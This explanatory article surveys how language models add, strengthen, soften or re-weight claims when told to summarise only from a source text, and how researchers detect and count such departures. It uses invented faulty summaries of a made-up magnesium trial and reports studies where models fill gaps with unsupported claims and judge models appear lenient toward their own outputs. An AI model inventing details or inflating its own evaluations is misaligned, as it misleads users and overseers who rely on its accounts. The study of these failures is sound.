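# How language models depart from explicit instructions when summarising or paraphrasing a text

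## What it means to stay within a source text

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train a neural network to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, then train it to follow instructions. Part of this second stage is preference training, in which the network learns from pairs of answers with the better one marked. People often use these models to summarise a text (give its main content in fewer words) or paraphrase it (give the same content in different words). The text the user supplies is the source text. Some users tell the model to use only what the source text contains. Models do not always follow this source-only instruction.

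A summary has two inputs. One is the prompt, which consists of the instruction, the source text and any earlier turns of the conversation. The other is parametric knowledge, which is what the model has retained from training in its numerical weights, or parameters. The model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens it has already produced, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random this choice is; at zero, the software takes the most probable token.

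The prompt, which includes the source text, and the weights learned in training both affect the probability of every word the model writes. Nothing in the calculation labels a word as coming from the source text or from training. If the source text is about magnesium and sleep, words that often appear with those terms in the training data become more likely, whether or not the source text contains them. An instruction to use only the source text adds more text to the prompt, and when it works, it does so by shifting the probabilities. The model still uses its weights, because it could not process English without them.

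For this reason, researchers tend to classify the content of a summary by its relation to the source text, without specifying where in the model it came from. In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) count a statement as contextual knowledge if the input entails it and as parametric knowledge if it does not. Their second category includes memorised facts, spontaneous generalisations and new inferences, so it is broader than the usual meaning of "parametric knowledge". Finding a claim that the source text does not support reveals little about how the model produced it.

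### An invented source and five faulty summaries

The following source text is an invention. No such trial took place.

> In a 12-week trial, 84 adults with mild insomnia took either a magnesium supplement or a placebo every evening. The supplement group fell asleep an average of 9 minutes sooner than the placebo group. Total sleep time did not differ between the groups. Six people taking the supplement reported stomach upset. The researchers concluded that the supplement may help some patients.

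Suppose a user asks for a summary of one or two sentences that adds nothing from outside the text. An acceptable summary would be: "In a 12-week trial of 84 adults with mild insomnia, those who took magnesium fell asleep 9 minutes sooner on average than those who took a placebo. The researchers concluded that magnesium may help some patients." The outputs below, also invented, each go wrong in a different way.

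| Departure | Faulty output |
|---|---|
| Added claim | "Adults with mild insomnia who took magnesium, a mineral that helps regulate muscle and nerve function, fell asleep 9 minutes sooner on average than those who took a placebo." |
| Strengthened claim | "Magnesium helps people with insomnia fall asleep faster." |
| Softened claim | "The researchers claim that adults with mild insomnia who took magnesium may have fallen asleep sooner than those who took a placebo." |
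| Unrequested question | "Adults with mild insomnia who took magnesium for 12 weeks fell asleep 9 minutes sooner on average than those who took a placebo. Would a higher dose work better?" |
| Shifted emphasis | "Six people taking magnesium reported stomach upset in a 12-week insomnia trial, and total sleep time was no different from placebo. The magnesium group did fall asleep 9 minutes sooner on average." |

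Strengthening means restating a claim as more certain or more general than it is in the source text. The example is a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole class. It omits the 84 adults, the 9 minutes and the word "mild", and presents a result from one trial as a fact about magnesium. Softening means restating a claim as less certain or less general. The faulty output presents the 9 minutes, a plain measurement in the source text, as an allegation. The source text does use the word "may", but it qualifies the conclusion about patients, not the measurement.

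A check for false or unsupported statements would pass the question about dosage, because the question asserts nothing about the trial. It would also pass the last output, where the emphasis has changed. A summary's emphasis depends on which points it keeps, how much room it gives them and what it puts first. Another departure, drift, shows only as it builds up over repeated rewrites or a long conversation. For example, one rewrite drops "mild" and the next drops "on average".

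### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful if it reports what the source text contains, and factual if what it reports is true of the world. It can be one without being the other. The clause about muscle and nerve function is factual but unfaithful. The acceptable summary above is faithful, but it isn't factual because the trial never happened. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries for testing error detectors, has a clearer example. If a passage describes water as having a smell, a summary that describes water as odourless is unfaithful, even though it is true.

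Papers use these terms inconsistently, and "hallucination" can mean either kind of failure. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers measure "factuality" against the source text, which makes it the same as faithfulness. The survey instead measures it against world knowledge, following *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020).

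Adding a true claim that is not in the source counts as a fault partly because the user asked what the document contains, and for some jobs that is the only useful answer. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, give the example of software that extracts information from clinical notes, which should preserve the symptoms a patient reported even where they conflict with medical knowledge. Another reason is that someone reading a mostly accurate answer cannot tell which sentences came from the source, as Mohammadi (2026) points out in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*. If true additions were allowed, that reader would have to check whether every sentence is true, usually with only the summary in hand. Mohammadi's scoring rules therefore count an added claim as a fault even when it is true.

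Maynez and colleagues argued that additions to summaries are generally acceptable if they improve the summary and are factual given the document and its background, though they noted that the field had no consensus on this. They held that a good sports report, for example, draws on an understanding of the game. In another of their examples, an article about the race for London mayor never gives the year of the election, but both a system and the journalist who wrote the human summary correctly added "2016". Their position is reasonable when nobody has said whether additions are allowed, but an instruction to use only the source rules them out for that user and that text.

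The same paper introduced the field's older division of hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the document. For example, one system called Sadiq Khan, a candidate in the article, a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the document, such as the first name "Nigel" for Zac Goldsmith. Later writers often describe the two classes as contradiction and addition. The division suited the systems of 2020, which garbled names and offices, but it only partly fits the magnesium example. The clause about nerve function is extrinsic, and the strengthened and softened versions could loosely be called intrinsic. The question and the change of emphasis fit neither class because they contain no unsupported span of text.

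### How strict an instruction is

Requests that users might regard as equivalent permit quite different things. The table runs from the loosest wording to the strictest.

| Wording | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this" | Nothing in so many words | Background knowledge, comments, questions, selection |
| "Be accurate" | False statements | True additions; whether the standard is the document or the world |
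| "Use only information in the document" | Outside facts, true ones included | Inferences from the document; questions and comments that carry no information |
| "Do not infer or extrapolate" | Conclusions that the document does not itself draw | Which points to keep; how far a paraphrase may move from the original words |

The prompts in published experiments fall at different points on this scale, and their labels do not always show where. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested an accuracy prompt with the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". They judge accuracy against the original text, whether or not its claims are well supported. But the prompt does not include that standard, so a model could add a true sentence about magnesium without introducing an inaccuracy.

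Tao and colleagues' strict prompt belongs in the third row because it tells the model to use only the provided passages and to avoid "introducing any additional information not found in the contexts". Mohammadi's added instruction begins "Answer only from the reference material above" and tells the model to acknowledge any part of the question that the material does not answer. This is withholding, and it matters most when a user asks a question about a text. Under Mohammadi's rules, the model can either say nothing or say "I don't know", but "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" still counts as a claim.

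Zahraei and colleagues went further. In their strict prompt, they tell the model to "report ONLY what the document states" and forbid it to add knowledge, opinion or judgment about whether the claim is true. They score a summary as faithful if it reports the source's claim intact and then warns, in a clearly separate note, that the claim may be wrong, but the strict prompt bans that note. An output can therefore be faithful and still break the instruction, as with the question about a higher dose.

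None of the four wordings covers emphasis. Tao and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for it, which asks for a response that "draws fairly from relevant contexts" and doesn't leave out details from any passage, even if they seem less relevant. A user who wants the model to stay within the source and also balance its emphasis has to ask for both.

### Where the strictest wording is ambiguous

No summary could satisfy "do not infer or extrapolate" if the instruction were read fully literally, because summarising means leaving things out, and an omission can change a claim. If a model cuts "on average" from the magnesium text, 9 minutes becomes everyone's result. Even the acceptable summary omits the stomach upsets and the unchanged sleep time, and a person deciding whether to buy the supplement might fairly object. Paraphrase raises the same difficulty with single words. A model can replace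 "fell asleep sooner" with "took less time to fall asleep", but not with "slept better", which a hurried reader might still accept.

Understanding a text also requires some inference, even to work out who "he" is in the second sentence, and Maynez and colleagues did not count anything a reader could infer from the document as a hallucination. Inferences that are plausible but not established by the text are harder to judge. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) describe a conversation in which Greg asks Betsy to pick up Johnny, apparently from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary has "their son Johnny", which is probably right, but no line of the conversation establishes it. Ferracane and colleagues call this a circumstantial inference. They think it may be reasonable in everyday talk, where speakers leave out what both of them know, but they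 regard inferring a patient's diabetes from a discussion of blood sugar as more consequential. Their test therefore depends partly on the stakes, which the instruction "do not infer" does not convey.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), a set of guidelines for human raters, asks them to imagine that they wrote the source text and consider whether they would accept the summary as accurate. Mohammadi's rules are more mechanical. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning doesn't count as a claim, and neither does advice unless it states a fact, but changing "may" to "will" or "most" to "all" does. The first approach catches harmful omissions but requires guessing how another person would react. The second is easier to apply consistently, but it works claim by claim, so it would miss the problem with the summary that leads with stomach upset. A sensible reading of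 the strictest instruction uses both, so that each statement is as strong as it is in the source text and the source's author would accept the whole summary as accurate.

### Controlled comparisons

A count of unsupported claims in a set of summaries cannot alone show what caused them. The texts may have been difficult, the model may have been weak, or nobody may have told it to keep to the text. A controlled study, as the term is used here, varies one thing and keeps the source text otherwise fixed. It may vary the instruction, the model, a claim in the text, or the number of times a model rewrites the text.

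Mohammadi ran the same 30 cases with and without the source-only wording in the instruction. Zahraei and colleagues instead varied the claim in the source text. They wrote 940 pairs of documents from templates averaging 264 words, with each document presenting its claim as the conclusion of a large study. Both documents in a pair use the same template, but one contains a claim that models accept as true and the other contains a conflicting claim. If a model reports the first claim as written and alters the second, the document's length and style can't explain the difference.

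Comparisons between models are harder to control. Peters and Chin-Yee gave ten models scientific abstracts from a common pool, but they reached some through a programming interface at a known temperature and others through a chat website whose temperature the company does not disclose. They adjusted for this statistically, which helps but is weaker than holding the temperature constant. Even a fixed temperature does not guarantee consistent results. In Mohammadi's earlier runs at temperature zero, one case produced the same verdicts in nine of ten runs on one day and the opposite answer in all three runs six days later.

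Whether a model has disobeyed depends on what it was told to do. Ferracane and colleagues' prompt asked only for a summary of the dialogue, so GPT-4 broke no explicit rule by writing "their son Johnny". The systems that Maynez and colleagues examined received no instruction. They had learned from BBC articles paired with one-sentence introductions by journalists, and those introductions often contained true information absent from the article, so a system that added material was imitating its examples. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, concedes a similar point about an experiment in which questions carry premises that the passage does not support. Since the main design never tells the model to reject such premises, a model that adopts one may simply be working out what would follow if it were true.

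Rates from studies of this kind describe what models do by default. They provide a baseline for measuring the effect of an instruction, which can be very large. In Mohammadi's test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts its material did not cover, and the source-only wording reduced that to zero. Someone who saw only the first figure might have concluded that the model was unable to avoid such claims.

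## How departures are detected and counted

In most studies of unsupported claims, a person or a program splits the model's output into single claims, checks whether the source text supports each one, labels it accordingly (for example, "supported" or "unsupported"), and combines the labels into a rate. Researchers carry out these steps in different ways, and their choices can change the result more than switching models does.

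### From claims to rates

The invented magnesium trial has one acceptable summary and five faulty ones. The summary with the added clause about muscles and nerves makes four claims:

- The participants were adults with mild insomnia.
- Some took magnesium and others took a placebo.
- The magnesium group fell asleep 9 minutes sooner on average.
- Magnesium is a mineral that helps regulate muscle and nerve function.

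The source text supports all of these except the last. Splitting all six summaries in the same way gives these counts:

| Summary | Claims | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 6 | 6 |
| Added claim | 4 | 3 |
| Strengthened claim | 1 | 0 |
| Softened claim | 3 | 3 |
| Unrequested question | 4 | 4 |
| Shifted emphasis | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 22 |

Researchers commonly report one of two rates:

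*Share of supported claims* = supported claims ÷ all claims = 22 ÷ 24 = 92%

*Share of outputs with an unsupported claim* = outputs with at least one unsupported claim ÷ all outputs = 2 ÷ 6 = 33%

Some metrics compute the share of supported claims in each output and then average those shares. That gives 79% here, because the one-claim summary "Magnesium helps people with insomnia fall asleep faster" counts as much as a summary with six claims.

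None of these figures shows that five of the six summaries are faulty. The summary phrased as a question and the one with shifted emphasis both pass. The softened summary also passes, because a text reporting that the magnesium group fell asleep sooner supports the weaker claim that they may have.

The two rates can differ much more. Suppose a model writes the acceptable summary seven times and adds the clause about muscles and nerves every time. Each summary then has seven claims, six of them supported, so 86% of claims are supported but 100% of outputs are faulty. If the model instead wrote seven summaries of seven claims each, six fully supported and one entirely made up, 86% of claims would still be supported, but only 14% of outputs would be faulty. The rate per output is the relevant one for someone who needs every summary to be free of unsupported claims.

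The share of outputs with at least one unsupported claim depends partly on their length. If each claim has the same probability *p* of being supported, independently of the others, an output with *n* claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.95, that is 23% for five claims and 64% for twenty. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but a model that writes longer outputs will usually score worse on this measure even if its individual claims are just as reliable.

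### How finely to split

A language model usually splits the summary into claims. Many researchers build on FActScore, a 2023 method that evaluates long answers one "atomic" fact at a time. *Averaging Bias* (2026) used FActScore's prompt to split 4,903 summary sentences from one dataset and 5,367 from another, which gave averages of 4.7 and 5.0 claims per sentence. The model did not see the source documents, so it could not check the claims against them as it split the sentences.

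A sentence can be divided into claims in more than one way. The clause about muscles and nerves counts as one claim above, but it could equally count as three: magnesium is a mineral, it helps regulate muscle function, and it helps regulate nerve function. The summary's share of supported claims would then fall from 75% to 50% with no change to its wording.

Models that split text into claims make few outright mistakes. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors compared 410 claims with the responses they came from and found one claim that misstated the response and three that were missing. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 segments, including five where the splitting had slightly changed the meaning. Such errors would hardly affect a count of invented facts, but they matter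 more in a study of strengthening, where the only fault may be a missing "may" that the splitting model could itself have dropped.

Splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring one, in which a statement with several parts was left whole and passed as supported on evidence for only some of them. Finer splitting does not always help, though. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), it improved results when each small claim came with its own evidence and a reliable label, but it could be useless or harmful when the labels were noisy. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites several earlier studies that found no consistent gain across verifiers of different strength, and *CREDENCE* (2026) cites work suggesting that the best level of detail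 depends on the verifier. Rates are therefore hard to compare between studies that split differently.

### Borderline claims and human annotators

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that, according to the document, it is true. All other claims go into a single class, whether they contradict the document, misinterpret it or cannot be verified from it. A claim such as "their son Johnny", where the text suggests the relationship without establishing it, must therefore be put in one class or the other.

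*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) adds a "not sure" category, mostly for sentences whose support depends on outside knowledge. In its dataset, 6% of GPT-5's sentences are unfaithful and another 16% are "not sure", so the model's failure rate is 6% or 22%, depending on whether the "not sure" sentences count as failures. There is a good case for the higher figure when the model was told to use only the source.

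Human annotators can also skip the splitting and mark the faulty words directly. *FaithBench* had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, who marked and labelled suspect spans in summaries by ten models and wrote down their reasons. Because models reword heavily, searching the source for identical words finds little, so the annotators used a browser tool that highlighted source sentences close in meaning to the marked span. They labelled a span "unwanted" if it was clearly a fault, "questionable" if people might dispute whether it was one, and "benign" if it was an addition that a reader would accept because it was true or sensible. Each summary received the worst label among its spans.

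The annotators agreed fairly well on clear cases. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.75 for distinguishing "unwanted" from fully consistent summaries, and fell to 0.58 when "questionable" became a separate class and benign additions counted as consistent. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

The choice of which labels to count also changes the ranking of the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes fourth of ten if only unwanted faults count and joint seventh if questionable and benign ones count too. Including them also raises the share of GPT-4o's summaries with faults from 39% to 66%. If a user has asked for a summary that adds nothing to the source text, a benign addition still breaks the instruction, so the higher figures are the relevant ones. But they overstate how often GPT-4o fails in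 general, because the benchmark consists of cases chosen to be hard.

### Entailment classifiers and their successors

Human annotation is slow, so many studies use an entailment classifier instead. This model estimates the probability that a source text entails a claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim. Researchers set a threshold and count claims that score above it as supported.

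Entailment classifiers test whether the source implies the summary, so a softened claim passes because the stronger original implies it. Testing the reverse direction as well would not solve the problem, because a summary that leaves anything out fails to entail the full text. Si and colleagues add that classifiers of this type perform poorly on fine-grained errors, and that most do not identify which words are at fault.

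*FaithBench* looked for passages where five popular detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten models' summaries, then tested a wider set of detectors on the resulting benchmark. All of them scored near 50%, the level expected from guessing at random, on balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on faulty summaries and its accuracy on sound ones. GPT-4-Turbo, prompted to act as a judge, did best at 58%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did worst at 45%.

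The selection partly explains these scores, since some detectors must be wrong wherever they disagree. But three versions of MiniCheck, a detector that had no role in the selection, scored only 50% to 55%. These 2024 results come from unusually difficult material, so they are weak evidence of how often a detector errs on an ordinary summary.

Si and colleagues, who built the detector FaithLens, tested newer detectors on 12 datasets covering summaries, answers based on retrieved documents, dialogue and multi-step reasoning. They scored the detectors by macro-F1, which gives the faithful and unfaithful classes equal weight and penalises both missed faults and false alarms.

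| Detector | Average macro-F1 | Standard deviation across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 75.6 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 7.0 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 5.9 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 4.6 |

FaithLens started as Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that averaged 56.3 on the same tests. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote a verdict and an explanation for each training example. Si and colleagues discarded examples that had wrong verdicts, had unhelpful explanations or added little variety, and trained the small model on the rest. They then used reinforcement learning to reward both correct verdicts and explanations that led an untuned copy of Llama to the correct verdict. Checking about 1,200 examples cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

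The low cost is a clearer advantage than the 0.3-point lead. FaithLens's scores range from 79.0 on a set of news summaries to 92.4 on another dataset. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of the benchmarks because earlier researchers had found 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. Si and colleagues also found that using GPT-4.1 to split the claims further changed no detector's average by more than half a point.

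Much of the gap between the 58% on *FaithBench* and the 86.4 comes from differences in the material and the scoring rather than from better detectors, since GPT-4o itself scored 56% on *FaithBench* and 76.1 on the newer tests. FaithLens returns only "faithful" or "hallucinated", which is not detailed enough for a study of strengthening.

### Judge models with a rubric

A judge model is a general language model that receives the source text, the output and a rubric, which lists labels and the rules for applying them. The rubric can define faults that an entailment classifier has no label for, such as softening or an unrequested question.

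Zahraei and colleagues used the open model Qwen-2.5 32B as their judge, with eight labels. Their prompt also states the claim to look for, so the judge does not have to find it. The rubric counts replacing "confirmed" with "suggests" as a fault, but not leaving out the number of researchers.

To evaluate a judge, researchers compare its labels with people's. Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. If 90% of claims are supported, a judge that calls every claim supported will agree with people 90% of the time and detect nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

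κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, and 0 in this example because *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.9.

Zahraei and colleagues had five people label 100 randomly chosen outputs without seeing the judge's labels. The majority label matched the judge's on 99 outputs using all eight labels (kappa 0.98), and on all 100 using the simpler distinction between faithful and unfaithful. This is strong evidence that the judge is reliable on this task, but finding no disagreements in 100 cases is still compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3%. The task is also narrow, involving a single known claim in a short document.

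There is less reason to trust judge models on other tasks. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) cites several studies in which they rated texts as faithful too often.

A metric can also fail because it does not fit the task. RAGAS is a standard tool for evaluating answers based on supplied documents. It uses a language model to split an answer into statements, and its faithfulness score is the share of statements that the documents support. Suppose a user asks how much sooner the magnesium group fell asleep and what dose they took, but the source text does not give the dose. A correct answer is "They fell asleep 9 minutes sooner. The text does not state the dose." If the metric treats the second sentence as unsupported, this answer scores 50%, the same as one that gives the correct time but invents a dose of 200 mg.

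Mohammadi labelled 20 responses by hand and found an unsupported or added claim in 15 of them. RAGAS gave all 20 less than a full score, including the five clean ones, and no cut-off separated the two groups. It counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. It agreed with the hand labels on 15 of the 20 responses, the same number as a metric that failed every response. Mohammadi's own judge, whose rubric allowed for withholding, agreed on 19. RAGAS measures whether a response stays within its context, so he does not regard this as a defect, but it makes the metric unsuitable when the right response is to say that the material has no answer.

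### Asking which of two texts is better

A judge can also compare two summaries and pick the more faithful one. This avoids having to define every label, and it produces the kind of data that preference training uses. But it only ranks the summaries. If both contain an invented dose, the judge still picks one, and the result does not show how often either model invents things.

The order of the texts can also affect the verdict. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models on pairwise comparisons. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

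Repeating the test would not have exposed the position bias, because a judge that always favours the same position gives the same verdict each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B scored 0.988 and 0.992 for consistency across repeated runs. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend measuring consistency and position bias together.

They also found that a judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicts its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences between chatbot answers, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. None of their three benchmarks tests whether a summary is faithful to its source text, so a high rank on all three would not show that a model can judge this reliably.

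They also found that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Chance agreement probably accounts for only part of this gap, because their raw agreement leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. They put chance agreement at about one third. By the formula above, a raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. On RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is always marked as better, the average gap is only about 10 points. Their advice to report kappa alongside raw agreement is sound, but the size of the MT-Bench gap does not necessarily apply to other tasks.

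### Paired documents and McNemar's test

Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair differ only in their claim, which models accept in just one version. Researchers can therefore compare a model's faithfulness to the two claims within each pair, as well as comparing the two overall rates.

The smallest difference they found was in a version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, trained without safety examples. The published figures imply these counts:

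| | Faithful to the conflicting claim | Unfaithful to the conflicting claim |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the accepted claim | 818 pairs | 70 pairs |
| Unfaithful to the accepted claim | 35 pairs | 17 pairs |

In 835 pairs the model had the same result on both versions, so they are no evidence of a difference. Only the other 105, called discordant pairs, show which version the model handled worse. The difference in faithfulness is (70 − 35) ÷ 940, or 3.7 percentage points. The paper reports 3.8 because it subtracts the rounded rates of 94.5% and 90.7%.

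McNemar's test asks how likely such an imbalance would be if the claim made no difference. In that case, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 52 or 53 of the 105 would fall on each side. With *b* = 70 and *c* = 35, and a small correction for using whole counts, the test statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = 34² ÷ 105 = 11.0

A value this large would occur by chance about 9 times in 10,000. The result is statistically clear even though the difference is small.

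However, the test depends on the labels being correct. The judge's validation does not rule out an error rate of up to 3%, which would be about 28 mislabelled outputs in each set of 940. If the errors were concentrated in one set, they could produce most of a net difference of 35 pairs. They could not explain the much larger differences that Zahraei and colleagues found in other models.

### What changes when the judge changes

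Mohammadi's test uses three-part questions, and the reference material covers only some of the parts. A judge gives each part its own verdict. Mohammadi checked the judge in three rounds and published the disagreements. In each round, he labelled all 30 parts of ten new responses without seeing the judge's verdicts.

In the first round, he and Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge, agreed on 28 of 30 parts, a kappa of 0.89. Both disagreements were over correct answers that included something extra, a case the rubric did not cover. He therefore added a verdict for parts that the model answers from the material but with an unsupported claim. In the next round, agreement fell to 18 of 30 and kappa to 0.45.

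The judge was responsible for only part of the drop. Of the 12 disagreements, Mohammadi attributed five to his own mistakes, three to added claims that the judge had missed, and four to borderline cases such as a change of emphasis. The two rounds also used different responses, and 30 parts is a small sample. After he wrote more precise rules, kappa was 0.52 with Haiku as judge and 0.61 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger model from the same company. He and both judges could easily tell whether a model had answered at all, but it remained hard to decide whether an answer was slightly stronger than the material.

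He then had both judges score the same responses. The table shows the share of covered parts each judge marked as answered with a claim added.

| Model and instruction | Haiku 4.5 as judge | Sonnet 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no source-only wording | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no source-only wording | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, source-only wording | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, source-only wording | 0.08 | 0.19 |

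When Haiku judges its own answers, the source-only wording seems to almost eliminate added claims. When Sonnet judges them, about one covered part in six still contains an added claim. The improvement is large with either judge, but the measured rate of remaining added claims depends on which one is used.

Changing the judge also removed a difference between the models. Without the source-only wording, and with Haiku as judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.10 higher than Llama 3.1 8B on the share of parts handled correctly (95% interval 0.01 to 0.19). With Sonnet as judge, the difference was −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.08), so the two models were indistinguishable.

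One explanation is that Haiku favours its own answers, and its count of added claims did differ most from Sonnet's on those. But Sonnet also found more added claims in Llama's answers than Haiku did, which suggests that Haiku is a lenient judge in general. Mohammadi notes that his data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The data also do not establish that Sonnet's higher figures are right, since Sonnet matched his hand labels on only two more of the 30 parts than Haiku did.

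Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore uses the correlation between judges' errors as a measure of reliability, along with accuracy and sensitivity to the order of the texts. Mohammadi's two judges come from the same model family and could make the same mistakes, and he has not yet tried a judge from another family.

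## Claims added that the source does not contain

The text about the invented magnesium trial does not give a dose. Reports of supplement trials usually do, so a model that has learned from many of them may write "200 mg of magnesium" when describing what participants took. The phrase fits the sentence so well that the reader does not notice it was added. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, attribute errors of this sort partly to the first stage of training, which favours plausible text whether or not a supplied document supports it.

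### Invention, background knowledge and inference

The dose is an invented detail. An added claim can also be true background knowledge, such as magnesium's role in muscle and nerve function, or an inference presented as something the text reported. For example, a model might write that the magnesium group "fell asleep sooner but woke earlier", inferring the earlier waking from a shorter time to fall asleep and an unchanged total sleep time. But the text is equally consistent with the participants spending longer awake during the night.

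An instruction to use only the document rules out the dose and the remark about nerves, but not necessarily the inference.

The three are hard to tell apart in real output. In one of Mohammadi's cases, the reference material says that a visa applicant has paid the UK's health surcharge and that family members are entitled to the same NHS care as the applicant. It does not say what the payment buys. A model that answers "healthcare is free for all of you" may have combined those two facts or recalled something about British visas from training, and a reader cannot tell which from the answer or the score.

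### Questions that the material only partly covers

Mohammadi deliberately left gaps in reference material to test how often models fill them. The test has 30 cases from five scenarios about UK immigration, international education and software tools. Each case gives the model some reference material and a three-part question. In one scenario, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score is needed and whether a 70% average is enough. Each scenario has six versions of the material: three that cover a single part each, one that covers the first two parts, one that covers the first and third, and one that covers all three. Across the 30 cases, the material covers 50 parts and leaves out 40.

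He ran each case five times each on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. The basic prompt was "You are an advisory assistant. Here is your reference material", followed by the material. He then repeated every run with the source-only instruction, which begins "Answer only from the reference material above" and tells the model to admit when the material leaves part of a question unanswered "instead of answering it from your own knowledge".

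| Measure | Haiku 4.5, basic prompt | Haiku 4.5, added instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, basic prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| The same, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 85% | 2% | 93% | 9% |
| Covered parts needlessly withheld | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| All parts handled correctly | 54% | 99% | 44% | 87% |

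Claude Haiku 4.5 judged every row except the second. Changing the judge greatly altered the count of claims added to *covered* parts, but the instruction removes at least nine tenths of the gap-filling whichever judge does the scoring.

This had no visible drawback for the larger model, but Llama 3.1 8B stopped giving some answers that the material contained. Most of the faults that remained under the instruction were claims stronger than the material supported, rather than new facts.

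Without the instruction, Haiku's rate also varied a lot by subject, from 40% of uncovered parts in the scenario about a spouse's rights to 97% in the one about automating job applications. With the instruction, Llama's remaining unsupported claims came mostly from the healthcare and job-application scenarios, where its rates were 16% and 13%. Some of the healthcare claims may be inferences rather than recalled facts, because that scenario contains the visa trap. Each figure rests on only about 40 parts, and Mohammadi treats the differences between scenarios as indicative at best.

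This is a pilot by one person, who wrote the cases and the rubric and did the hand labelling. Haiku's score under the instruction is close to the maximum, so the test could not distinguish it from a better model. The test also measures question answering from a text, not summarising. When a user asks about an English test score, the model has to either give a number or say that it can't. A model summarising the magnesium trial can leave out the dose because nobody has asked for it, so 71% probably overstates how often the same model would fill gaps in an ordinary summary. However, a summary of a long report contains many more sentences in which an extra fact could appear.

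### Summaries under a strict instruction

Vectara, which sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a public leaderboard that tests models on summarising. Every model gets the same prompt, whose first rule is "Summarize using only the information in the given passage," "Do not infer" and "Do not use your internal knowledge." Other rules forbid a preamble, limit the summary to 20% of the passage's length and require the model to keep the passage's tone. If the content is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient, the model must reply only "I am unable to summarize this text."

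Vectara's prompt is about as strict as published prompts get. Its detector, HHEM, then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals do not count towards this rate, so Vectara also publishes an answer rate, which would reveal a model that had lowered its hallucination rate by declining difficult passages.

HHEM classifies each summary as a whole. A summary may fail because it contains an outside fact, a garbled number or an overstated finding, and the leaderboard does not separate these errors. Its failure rates are therefore an imperfect measure of how often models add facts.

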